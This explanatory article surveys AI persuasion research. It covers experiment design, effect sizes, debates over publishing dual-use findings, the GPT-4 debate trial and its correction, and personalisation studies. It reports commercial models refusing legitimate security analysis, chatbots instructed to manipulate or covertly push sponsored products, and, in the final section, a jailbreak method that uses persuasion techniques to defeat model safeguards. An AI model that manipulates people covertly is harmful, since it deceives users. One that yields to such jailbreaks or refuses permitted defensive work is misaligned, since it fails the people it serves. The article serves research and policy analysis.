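# Studies of AI persuasion: measuring a risk or advancing a capability

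## What persuasion studies measure and how publishing them can help or harm

Researchers who study AI persuasion measure how much artificial intelligence can change what people believe and do by talking or writing to them. Most of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical study, researchers pay volunteers to discuss a policy, a product or a rumour with a model, then measure how much their opinions have changed. The methods come from social psychology and political science, where researchers have long run similar experiments on advertisements and doorstep canvassing.

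The results are dual-use, meaning they can help or harm. An election authority worried about persuasive chatbots needs to know how strong they are and what makes them stronger, and a propagandist who wants to build one needs the same information. Researchers therefore have to decide how much detail to publish and whether to share the transcripts, the code and any model they trained.

Writers on the subject usually separate persuasion from manipulation. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as bypassing that process by deceiving them. Manipulation can also work through pressure or by exploiting a weakness such as fear. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction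 but counts manipulation as one kind of persuasion. Although the study is about manipulation, its outcome measure is named "persuasive efficacy" because a change of opinion looks the same on a rating scale however it was produced.

### The standard experiment

In most persuasion experiments, participants first rate how far they agree with a statement. Researchers then randomly assign each participant either to a conversation in which an AI model tries to persuade them or to a control conversation with no persuasive aim. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation, in percentage points on a scale from 0 to 100.

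In experiments on British policy questions, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate one of ten policy positions on three questions and averaged the answers. Some participants then held a text conversation with an AI model, and others with a human persuader from an online panel. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political subject. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

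Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the lay persuaders' listeners ended with an average rating 4.7 points higher than the control group's. The AI models' listeners averaged a further 8.2 points higher, so the AI's persuasive effect was 12.9 points.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance comes from the conversations. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as people answering a question slightly differently the second time. The opening rating lets researchers compare people who started from similar positions, which makes the estimate more precise. Other teams use the same basic design. Respondents in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* answered the same three policy questions before and after. In a 2024 experiment on conspiracy beliefs by Costello,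 Pennycook and Rand, the control group talked with the model about a neutral topic, according to the journalism site Nieman Lab.

A measured persuasive effect depends on what the control group did. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group cards to read, chosen to favour one side. Their results therefore show how much more a conversation persuades people than one-sided reading does, and can't be compared directly with effects that other researchers measured against small talk. The difference matters most in their health trial, where people chose between two fictitious food supplements. The cards in that trial were presented as focus-group reviews and worked unusually well. People who talked with one version of the model were less likely to strengthen their existing preference than people who had only read the cards.

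The average persuasive effect also doesn't show how many people changed sides. A shift of a dozen points can mean that many people crossed the midpoint of the scale, or that people who already agreed came to agree more strongly. Among participants who began by opposing the position, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

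### Success, propensity, reach and lasting effect

The claim that a model is persuasive can refer to any of four quantities. Success in a test is the persuasive effect described above, which researchers measure in people who have agreed to take part and are reading attentively. Propensity is how readily a model tries to persuade when asked or given the chance. Reach is how many people encounter the model's arguments and pay attention to them. Lasting effect in the world is any change in opinions, or in conduct such as voting and donating, that remains weeks or months later.

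Akbulut and colleagues measured both success and propensity in a study of Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. In another, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive. They used a second language model to count eight kinds of manipulative cue in the conversations on public policy, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. The cues appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

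On public policy, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions, even though one manipulated more. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller changes of belief. This may not be causal, since the model may have appealed to fear when a conversation was already going badly. A safety team can learn something about how a model behaves by counting its manipulative attempts, but it can't infer the model's influence from that count.

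Measuring reach and lasting effect requires other kinds of evidence. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening, and surveys that pay people to take part don't test whether a message can get attention. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months.

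### How models compare with human persuaders

By the spring of 2025, several teams had compared how persuasive models and people were, and their results disagreed. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven of these studies, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons. They converted each comparison to a common measure, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. A positive *g* here means the model was more persuasive, and zero means the two were equally persuasive.

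The pooled estimate was *g* = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.048 to 0.093), so models and humans were about equally persuasive on average. Because *g* here compares models with human persuaders, it could be near zero even if both changed people's opinions a good deal.

The results behind the average vary widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance in sampling. Some studies measured whether people followed advice in a quiz, while others measured how effective readers found a vaccination message. When they tested the type of model, the subject and the format separately, none explained a statistically significant share of the variation. Together, the three accounted for 82% of it, and one-off messages came out weaker than conversations. But Hölbling and colleagues caution that fitting that many factors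 to twelve data points can produce a close match by chance.

Their sample also runs only from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Parity is the right starting point for models of that period, but it describes later ones poorly. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to prepare.

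### What a study can release

A persuasion study can give other people findings, techniques, data or trained systems. A finding is a statement about what works, for example that replies with more checkable facts persuade better. A technique is a procedure that others can follow, such as a set of instructions to the model or a method for choosing the most persuasive of several draft replies. The data are the conversations and each participant's ratings before and after. A trained system is a working model that either persuades people itself or scores another model's replies for their likely effect.

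In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that these outputs help different people. A new insight matters most to skilled groups that could almost have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less skilled people, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. A model's trained weights, the learned numbers that make it run, matter most to people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

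Developers can train a model on transcripts that record how much each listener's views changed, because these show both what the persuader wrote and how well it worked. Costello, Pennycook and Rand made their conversations about conspiracy theories public. Readers could browse thousands of them and, according to Nieman Lab, filter them by how much each person had changed their mind. The study's files are also in an open archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

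Two years later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and that funded the 2026 experiments, took the opposite approach. Hackenburg and colleagues published the numerical data and code needed to reproduce their results, along with 24 example conversations. The institute's policy forbids sharing the rest. They say this is because the transcripts often contain personal data, and because transcripts with persuasion outcomes attached could be used to train persuasion models. This keeps most of the scientific value of openness, since other researchers can recompute the estimates, but it prevents them from searching the withheld conversations for patterns that nobody thought to measure.

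### Who gains more from publication

In their framework, Shevlane and Dafoe, of the University of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, consider only whether publishing a piece of research will on balance increase deliberate misuse or help to prevent it. They leave out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories. A study that would increase misuse on balance could therefore still deserve publication.

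The effect of publishing depends heavily on whether an attacker or defender would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Publication adds little for attackers if they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count the argument, often made by researchers, that a rival group will soon publish the same result. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to take, since otherwise each group can excuse itself by pointing to the next. Publication may also add little for defenders, since a large social media company with its own AI researchers may already know what a paper reveals, and a warning is redundant if the danger was obvious.

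To misuse published research, attackers must also come across it, understand it and supply whatever it leaves out. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to have found it alone. Who falls in that zone depends on what is published, because few people can exploit a difficult theoretical insight but almost anyone can use a ready-made tool. Some persuasion techniques are nearly as easy to use as such a tool. Of the eight strategies that Hackenburg and colleagues compared in 2025, the most effective was an instruction to supply facts and evidence, which anyone with a chatbot can type.

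The effect of publishing also depends on how far knowledge transfers between defence and attack. A forger can learn how to avoid detection from the design of a system that detects machine-written text. Knowledge useful for attack may help defenders less. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a fallout shelter. Persuasion research probably falls between these cases. A teacher who knows which arguments move people can prepare pupils for them, but someone writing such arguments can use that knowledge more directly.

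Finally, the effect of publishing a weakness depends on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to distribute. In software, programmers can often write a patch within weeks that closes the hole completely, and automatic updates carry it to every user. Fixes can be harder in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks in each building. Some weaknesses have no such remedy, as with viruses for which no vaccine exists.

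Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because AI often exploits the ordinary ways people deal with one another. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. Such fraud exploits people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Warning the public about fake text has a similar drawback, since people who grow suspicious of everything they read will also distrust what is true.

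Persuasion fits this pattern closely. A listener who changes her mind after hearing a well-supported argument is being reasonable, and nobody would want to prevent that. The alternative is for listeners to reject only bad arguments, but the evidence that they can is discouraging. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of false claims in each conversation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and found almost no correlation (0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

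A company that runs a model can fix it centrally by changing the model's behaviour for every user at once. This doesn't affect models that people download and run on their own machines.

### GPT-2 and Grover

The debate about publishing language models began in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the trained weights of the larger versions at once. It feared that others would mass-produce plausible text: fake product reviews, fake comments and fake news. OpenAI chose a staged release and described it as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The phrase comes from computer security, where the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later. The largest weights appeared 264 days after the announcement, by the count of Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

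Before the final stage of GPT-2's release, Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, built and published their own version to show that an attacker could do the same and that partial publication was futile. Their demonstration is strong evidence about people with graduate training in machine learning and access to computing power, but much weaker evidence about a fraudster with neither, who could not have built one of the larger versions and depended on someone else to publish it.

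A team at the University of Washington went further with Grover, a model they designed to write fake news. They believed that defenders should imitate what an attacker would do. The team published the code and dataset with the paper. They first gave the larger weights only to researchers who emailed them, then released them to everyone several months later. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the team used reasoning from computer security, arguing that attackers could easily build such a model anyway and that knowledge of the attack helps people prepare a defence.

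Part of that defence was detection, since a model that writes fake news can also help to recognise it. But when the Grover team ran Grover's articles through the detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector can apply the same filter, and Shevlane and Dafoe see this as a reason not to make the detector freely available. This suggests that even defensive tools may not be safe to share.

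The episode also shows that a reassuring assessment can quickly become outdated. Some critics of OpenAI's caution had argued that nobody could run a disinformation campaign with GPT-2 because its output was so hard to control. Soon afterward, Grover and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, could take details such as a headline and write text to match. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to consider the models likely to follow from their work as well as the weaknesses of the current one.

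### The arguments for openness and for restraint

Supporters of openness say that defenders cannot protect people against a threat they do not understand. Richard Socher, then Salesforce's chief scientist, argued that researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against malicious uses. Critics reply that knowledge protects people only if somebody can act on it. Where no affordable fix exists, publication gives attackers a method without giving defenders a way to stop it. For persuasion, the organisations best placed to act are probably the AI companies and large platforms, many of which have the staff to run the experiments themselves. Most regulators, journalists and small charities do not, so published studies may be their only source of this knowledge.

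The other main argument for openness is that attackers will get the knowledge anyway. This argument is strong when the attacker is a state with its own AI laboratories. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that researchers should consider all possible wrongdoers, instead of considering only the most capable and concluding that nothing can stop them.

Commey has turned this dispute into a small mathematical model. It concerns the release of model weights, with most of its examples from cybersecurity, but the reasoning carries over. Suppose that a developer withholds a capability and that each group eventually finds a substitute at a random moment, with a constant chance λ per year. The average wait is then 1/λ years, and the probability that the group still lacks a substitute after *t* years is e^(−λt). Immediate release adds something only for those who would still have been waiting. If the capability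 is worth *q* to a group, the expected gain from release at time *t* is therefore

*q* × e^(−λt).

In his baseline, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so they wait about 1.05 and 1.43 years on average. After one year, release has added 39% of *q* for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. If the capability is equally useful to both, withholding it has held the defenders back more. Opportunistic wrongdoers with no other way to get the capability have a λ close to zero, so release adds almost all of *q* for them.

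Commey stresses that these rates are illustrations, not estimates. They show how the two camps can both be right about different people. A foreign propaganda service resembles the sophisticated adversary, for whom publication changes little, while a small-time swindler resembles the opportunist, who gains nearly everything from it.

The case for restraint rests largely on that second group and on the permanence of release. A developer can close an online service, but cannot recall weights or transcripts that thousands of people have copied. Delay also gives defenders time to prepare. Critics of restraint reply that this time is worthless unless defenders use it, and that restriction has its own drawbacks. A company that sells access to a model profits from keeping it closed, so its safety arguments also serve its commercial interest. Commey notes that a company may also be biased toward releasing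 too much when openness wins users and other people are harmed by misuse.

How much a head start is worth depends on the speed of the fix. Commey considers a developer who gives selected defenders early access for a period τ and then releases to all. The defenders gain an exclusive advantage only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they finish at a constant rate μ, the probability of that is

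μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Take a head start of one year and the adversaries' rate of 0.95. If a fix takes a month on average, as a software patch might, defenders win the race about 93% of the time. If it takes ten years, as a change in reading habits might, they win about 6% of the time. The durations are invented, but the gap between the two results is the reason why responsible disclosure transfers so badly from software to social life.

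### Gated release and current publication norms

Gated release is a compromise between these positions. Researchers give data, code or models only to applicants who pass a review or accept conditions of use. Grover's email stage was a simple version of this. A developer can also keep the model on its own servers and let approved users send it requests, so that it can monitor them and withdraw access. The UK institute is stricter with its transcripts, which no outside applicant can obtain.

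Restricting access to approved researchers suits persuasion data fairly well in principle, because only a modest number of researchers have a legitimate need for annotated transcripts, and most work at institutions that can vouch for them. But someone has to review the applications, applicants without a well-known employer may be rejected for poor reasons, and a single careless recipient can leak the data.

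Access controls can also block people with legitimate uses. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in to its own systems in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack records because their safeguards treated them as offensive hacking material. The team completed the analysis with a model it ran itself. Commey uses the incident to argue that developers should measure how often safeguards obstruct legitimate defenders.

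Publication norms in AI loosely call for something like gating. A checklist for authors, reproduced in *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), says that models with a high risk of misuse should come "with necessary safeguards to allow for controlled use of the model", such as usage guidelines or access restrictions. The same guidelines acknowledge that effective safeguards are difficult and call only for a good-faith effort. *Beyond Disclosure*, a legal paper on privacy, answers that the question does not apply because it releases no data or models. It also appeals to counterfactual possession, the idea that people could get the information elsewhere, by saying that it describes techniques in no more detail than earlier publications.

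Practice in the neighbouring field of cybersecurity falls short of even this standard. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that attack computer systems. In 31, the authors acknowledged that their work was dual-use, but only 8 of the 54 contained a concrete countermeasure, such as reporting a flaw, restricting access or giving specific advice to defenders.

Researchers released source code or prompts with 27 of the 54 papers. They acknowledged dual use in 19 of those, compared with 12 of the 27 papers for which they withheld such material. When researchers acknowledged the danger, they released the tools more often than they withheld them, so an ethics paragraph is poor evidence that anyone has reduced a risk.

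### Questions for each case

Commey proposes that anyone defending a release decision should name the groups it affects, list the other ways those groups could get the same capability, and state what protection will be in place and when. For persuasion research, this means answering four questions.

Publishing a paper that reports an average effect is very different from offering a download of a model trained to persuade, and many projects release several things at once.

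The harm from publishing a persuasion technique depends partly on who could already use it. This has to be assessed for casual users as well as governments and large companies, because a publication that tells one group nothing new can give another an ability it lacked.

A persuasion study has been used when someone has trained a model on its data, run its technique or built a test from it. Citations show only that other researchers read the paper. Use by academics and companies is easier to trace than use by criminals, who do not publish.

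A paper's recommendation doesn't protect anyone until somebody adopts it, for example as a change to a model, a platform rule or a legal requirement. Even then, evidence is needed that the measure reduces the persuasive effect and that the study contributed to its adoption.

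## The GPT-4 debate experiment and personalised arguments

Political campaigns have long used microtargeting, which means adapting messages to particular groups of voters. Cost limited the practice, because somebody had to profile the voters and write each version. A language model can write a new version for every reader almost for free, so researchers asked whether chatbots would be much more persuasive if they had access to personal information. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in live debates. Its headline result, 81% higher odds of agreement, is easy to misread, and the researchers have since corrected the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

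### How the debates worked

Salvi and colleagues recruited 900 American adults between December 2023 and April 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants first reported their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Every five minutes, the debate platform matched each participant who was ready with an opponent, either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4.

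In half of the debates, one side could see these six facts about the other. Human debaters had to decide for themselves how to use them. GPT-4 received the facts in its prompt, with political orientation marked as important and instructions to "astutely use this information" but never mention it.

The platform also chose the topic and the sides at random, so participants often had to argue for a position they did not hold. The 30 topics, such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms, fell into three groups of ten according to how strongly people felt about them. There were twelve conditions with 50 debates each, one for every combination of opponent (human or GPT-4), topic group, and whether the opponent had personal facts about the participant.

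Before learning which side they would argue, participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5. They then had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage. After the debate, participants rated their agreement again.

Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings of participants who had argued for the proposition, so that a higher number always meant more agreement with the opponent. A rating of *A* became 6 − *A*. If someone argued for school uniforms and moved from 4 to 3, the reversed ratings would go from 2 to 3, a gain of one point for the opponent.

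Every result is a comparison with debates between two humans who had no personal facts about each other. No group had a neutral conversation, so the trial doesn't measure a persuasive effect in the sense most other studies use.

### What 81% higher odds means

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Salvi and colleagues estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds of a higher final rating, allowing for the participant's starting opinion. The last column of the table converts their estimates into the percentage of people who would end on their opponent's side, assuming that 25% would do so after an ordinary debate with a human.

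| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | Share ending on the opponent's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | baseline | – | 25% |
| Human with personal facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 29% |
| GPT-4 with personal facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 38% |

A 25% chance of a final rating of 4 or 5 is realistic for a participant with a typical starting opinion, based on the coefficients in an earlier version of the study, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*. A 25% chance means odds of 0.25/0.75, or 0.333. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 0.333 × 1.812 = 0.604, which is a chance of 0.604/1.604, or about 38%.

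The increase is therefore 13 percentage points, or about 50% more people. If 81% more people had agreed, the share would have been 45%. The gap between the two readings grows as the starting share rises. If 60% of people would have agreed anyway, 81% more would be 109%, which is impossible, while 81.2% higher odds gives 73%. The 38% estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 30% to 46%.

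Salvi and colleagues also report that GPT-4 with personal facts was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. This is the same result in another form, since 1.812/2.812 is 0.644. Ties are easy to get on a five-point scale, so excluding them matters. The science news service Scimex, in *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, reported that GPT-4 was more persuasive "64% of the time" and did not mention the ties. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, likewise wrote that it won in roughly two-thirds of trials.

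The average ratings are easier to interpret. Participants who faced GPT-4 with personal facts finished 0.36 points closer to their opponent's side than those who faced a human, which is 9% of the scale. In the working paper, Salvi and colleagues reported that people moved 0.14 points towards GPT-4's side and 0.22 points away from human opponents' side, so more than half of the gap came from people who debated humans moving further towards the side they had been assigned.

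They suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing their own arguments before reading any reply. GPT-4 may have had to overcome this self-persuasion before it could persuade anyone, in which case 0.14 understates its influence. The trial did not include a group that wrote arguments and received no reply, which would have shown whether this happened.

### The correction to the personalisation result

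The working paper covered 820 participants and reported that GPT-4 with personal facts had 81.7% higher odds of persuasion than humans. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage was 21.3% and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.31; if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 31% of the time). The study later added 40 debates between humans in which one side had personal facts. These brought in the remaining 80 participants and barely changed the main results.

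A much more important change came in September 2026. It concerned the comparison between GPT-4 with personal facts and GPT-4 without them, which shows what the personal information adds. Both the working paper and the journal article gave *p* = 0.04, just inside the usual threshold of 0.05, and concluded that GPT-4 with the facts strongly outperformed GPT-4 without them. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error in the article and gave the correct value as 0.07, which is above the threshold.

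The corrected estimate is that personal facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so they might have made no difference or might have more than doubled the odds. Salvi and colleagues now write that they cannot conclusively establish an advantage from personalisation, which they attribute to the small number of debates in each condition. GPT-4 with the facts still clearly beat human debaters. GPT-4 without them did not beat humans significantly, but this is not evidence that the two versions differ.

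The mistaken reading persisted after the correction. In October 2026, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cited the 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and described a consensus on the "decisive role" of personalisation. Its own experiment used personalised arguments from every model tested, so it could not show whether personalisation helped.

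The text of the debates gives little evidence that GPT-4 tailored its style. Salvi and colleagues compared features such as emotional tone, pronouns and analytical language, and found GPT-4's writing very similar whether or not it had facts about its opponent. They suggest that the facts changed which issues GPT-4 raised, but they did not test this.

They also found no significant advantage on the topics where opinions were meant to be strongest (+64.2%, *P* = 0.14). This is only weak evidence that strong opinions protect people from persuasion. The grouping came from a separate survey with only 20 raters per topic, which placed abortion and the death penalty among the weakest opinions and school uniforms among the strongest. According to the working paper, the grouping matched participants' own strength of opinion very poorly.

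### Release and response

Salvi and colleagues made the debate dataset public on Hugging Face and printed GPT-4's full prompts in the working paper. They did not train a model. They advised online platforms and social media companies, in general terms, to take the threat seriously and do more to counter AI persuasion. The one countermeasure they described was to have language models write personalised replies to deceptive posts, to help other people who read those posts.

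*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) followed up this last idea by testing replies adapted to their context and found, as its title indicates, that they can be more persuasive than generic ones. This is a research result, not a protection in use. Researchers who cite the debate trial do not mention any regulation or platform rule that followed from it, and the advice was so broad that it would be hard to tell whether anyone had adopted it. Two members of the original team, Salvi and Horta Ribeiro, wrote in 2026 that the rules for disclosing advertising inside chatbots were "still emerging".

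### Experiments on tailored messages

Other researchers had already found conflicting results on personalisation. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

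Personal data helped less in political experiments. Hackenburg and Margetts gave a language model people's demographic details and found that its political messages became no more persuasive. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into this result, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tried one model and one way of prompting it, and expected that later work might find an advantage. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reported that AI messages moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but that tailored messages did no better than a single generic one. In much larger experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues later found that personalisation added an average of 0.43 points.

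*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested charity appeals with real money. Participants saw six short social media posts for cancer charities and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Either people or GPT-4.5 had written the posts. Some posts matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were aimed at a different kind of person.

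In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts did not raise significantly larger donations than generic ones. In the second, with 642, an average personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. For the second study, Caffier and colleagues kept the same AI-written posts and replaced only the human-written ones, asking people to write for readers like themselves. The gain in the second study is therefore little evidence that the model is especially good at personalisation.

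Readers' ratings of the AI-written posts in the second study support the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, generic posts scored 4.94 and personalised posts 4.93, but posts aimed at the wrong kind of reader scored 4.55, so a campaign with inaccurate data about its readers could do worse than one with no data.

### Experiments on advertising

Meguellati and colleagues tested advertisements matched to personality. They showed 400 people a one-line phone advertisement, written by either GPT-3.5 or a person, and aimed at people high in either openness to new experience or neuroticism, a tendency to worry. People high in openness rated GPT-3.5's openness advertisement 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 from everyone else. The intended readers of the neuroticism advertisement were slightly less inclined to buy the phone than others were, though the difference was not significant.

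Even the openness result is less convincing than it looks, because Meguellati and colleagues compared different people's ratings of the same advertisement, and open-minded people may just like phone advertisements more. To rule this out, they would have needed to compare how the same kind of reader responded to tailored and generic versions.

Their next experiment used no personal data. They showed 800 people pairs of complete advertisements, with pictures, built on general appeals such as expert authority or popularity. People preferred the AI's version to the human one 59.1% of the time. The models were newer and the task was different, so the two experiments can't show that general appeals work better than personal ones, but the AI did beat human advertisers without a profile of its audience.

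In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that only listed those books first, the share was slightly higher, at 26.8%. It rose to 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.

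The chatbots adapted their sales talk to the shopper far more often for sponsored books than for others. Shoppers chose sponsored books more often when the chatbots did this, but the association was stronger for two other tactics, adding warnings to descriptions of rival books and describing the rivals in a flat, perfunctory way. Salvi and colleagues let the models choose their own tactics, so these are correlations. Shoppers who were already interested may have drawn out more personal replies.

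Disclosure gave little protection. Warning shoppers beforehand and labelling each promoted book "Sponsored" only reduced the share who chose one to 55.5%, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it persuaded fewer people (40.7%), but only 14.6% of shoppers noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues therefore recommended stronger measures than labels, including independently auditing chatbots' instructions and separating product recommendations from sales.

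These experiments modestly support the concern about personal data. Personalised messages sometimes persuade better than generic ones, particularly in studies of consumer messages and donations, but the gains are small or uncertain, and on political questions they have mostly been close to zero. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) also describes the effects of microtargeting as modest. The shopping results are a better reason for worry, and they depended on instructing the AI to persuade customers in conversation, without giving it any personal data about them.

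### What defenders and attackers could learn

The debate trial showed that in early 2024 a widely available model with a simple prompt could out-argue ordinary people in a short written debate. This was a useful measurement of risk, and the random assignment makes it credible. The trial became known for the danger of personalised arguments, but its evidence on that was much weaker. With 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, it was too small to measure what personal facts added, and for more than two years its published conclusion overstated the evidence. A regulator who relied on it might have restricted the use of personal data but not the use of generic persuasive chatbots.

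The trial probably taught would-be manipulators little. Campaigns and advertisers already knew about microtargeting, and anyone with a chatbot could have thought of telling it a reader's age and politics. The published prompt saves a few minutes of work. It might help a casual user who had never considered the idea, but later experiments suggest that the personal details would add little.

The dataset could be more useful for training a persuasive model, but only 300 of the 600 debates involved GPT-4, and its contributions were a few sentences long. The researchers also could not say what made its personalised arguments work. They suggested ways to get stronger effects, such as using personality traits and moral values, writing better prompts or training a model for the purpose, but these were too general to serve as a method. A skilled propagandist would still have had to do the experiments.

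## The forty-technique persuasion taxonomy and its use against model safeguards

The researchers who ran the GPT-4 debates could not say what made GPT-4's arguments work. Psychologists and communication scholars have spent decades naming and testing the techniques people use to persuade each other. *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) classifies 40 of these techniques in a taxonomy and uses them for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards should refuse. Because the taxonomy summarized published social science but was also a guide to a new kind of attack, Zeng, Lin and colleagues had to decide how much of their work to release.

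### Where the categories came from

The taxonomy groups techniques by features such as the source of a message, its content and its intended audience. The paper reports 13 groups, which it calls strategies, although its table has 15 headings. One strategy relies on credibility, for example by citing an expert. Another relies on commitment and includes the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone makes a small request to prepare the listener for a larger one. The paper defines each technique and gives an example of its use on a person, such as persuading a smoker to quit.

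Zeng and colleagues linked every technique to earlier research, citing 20 works published between 1964 and 2017. Three general works cover 29 of the 40 techniques: a textbook by Richard Perloff, a review article by Robert Cialdini and Noah Goldstein, and a handbook chapter by James Dillard and Leanne Knobloch.

The researchers also drew on computer science. In 2019, Xuewei Wang and colleagues worked on a dialogue system to persuade people to support good causes. In 2021, Jiaao Chen and Diyi Yang trained models to recognise persuasive strategies in good-faith written requests. The taxonomy's six authors included Yang, as well as Weiyan Shi and Jingwen Zhang, who had worked on the 2019 system.

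A shared list of persuasion techniques has many harmless uses. Researchers can use it to label the techniques in a conversation and compare results across teams, which is hard when each team invents its own categories. It can also help people design persuasive messages for good purposes. In *The dark side of AI chatbots*, Hirsch reports that Shi studies how models could use persuasion to encourage charitable giving and support health interventions.

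Zeng and colleagues classed 31 techniques as ethical and nine, including threats and false promises, as unethical, based on whether the person being persuaded suffers negative effects. This differs from the distinction between persuasion and manipulation. The taxonomy classes time pressure and exploiting confirmation bias as ethical, but Google DeepMind's study of manipulation counted false urgency as a manipulative cue. Using the "unethical" label to detect manipulation would therefore miss some of it.

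### Applying the techniques to models

Most earlier jailbreak researchers had treated models as machines, for example by using an algorithm to search for gibberish strings that would defeat the safeguards. Zeng and colleagues reasoned that models trained on human writing might respond to the same appeals as people do. They reported success rates of at least 92% within ten trials on Meta's Llama 2 7b Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

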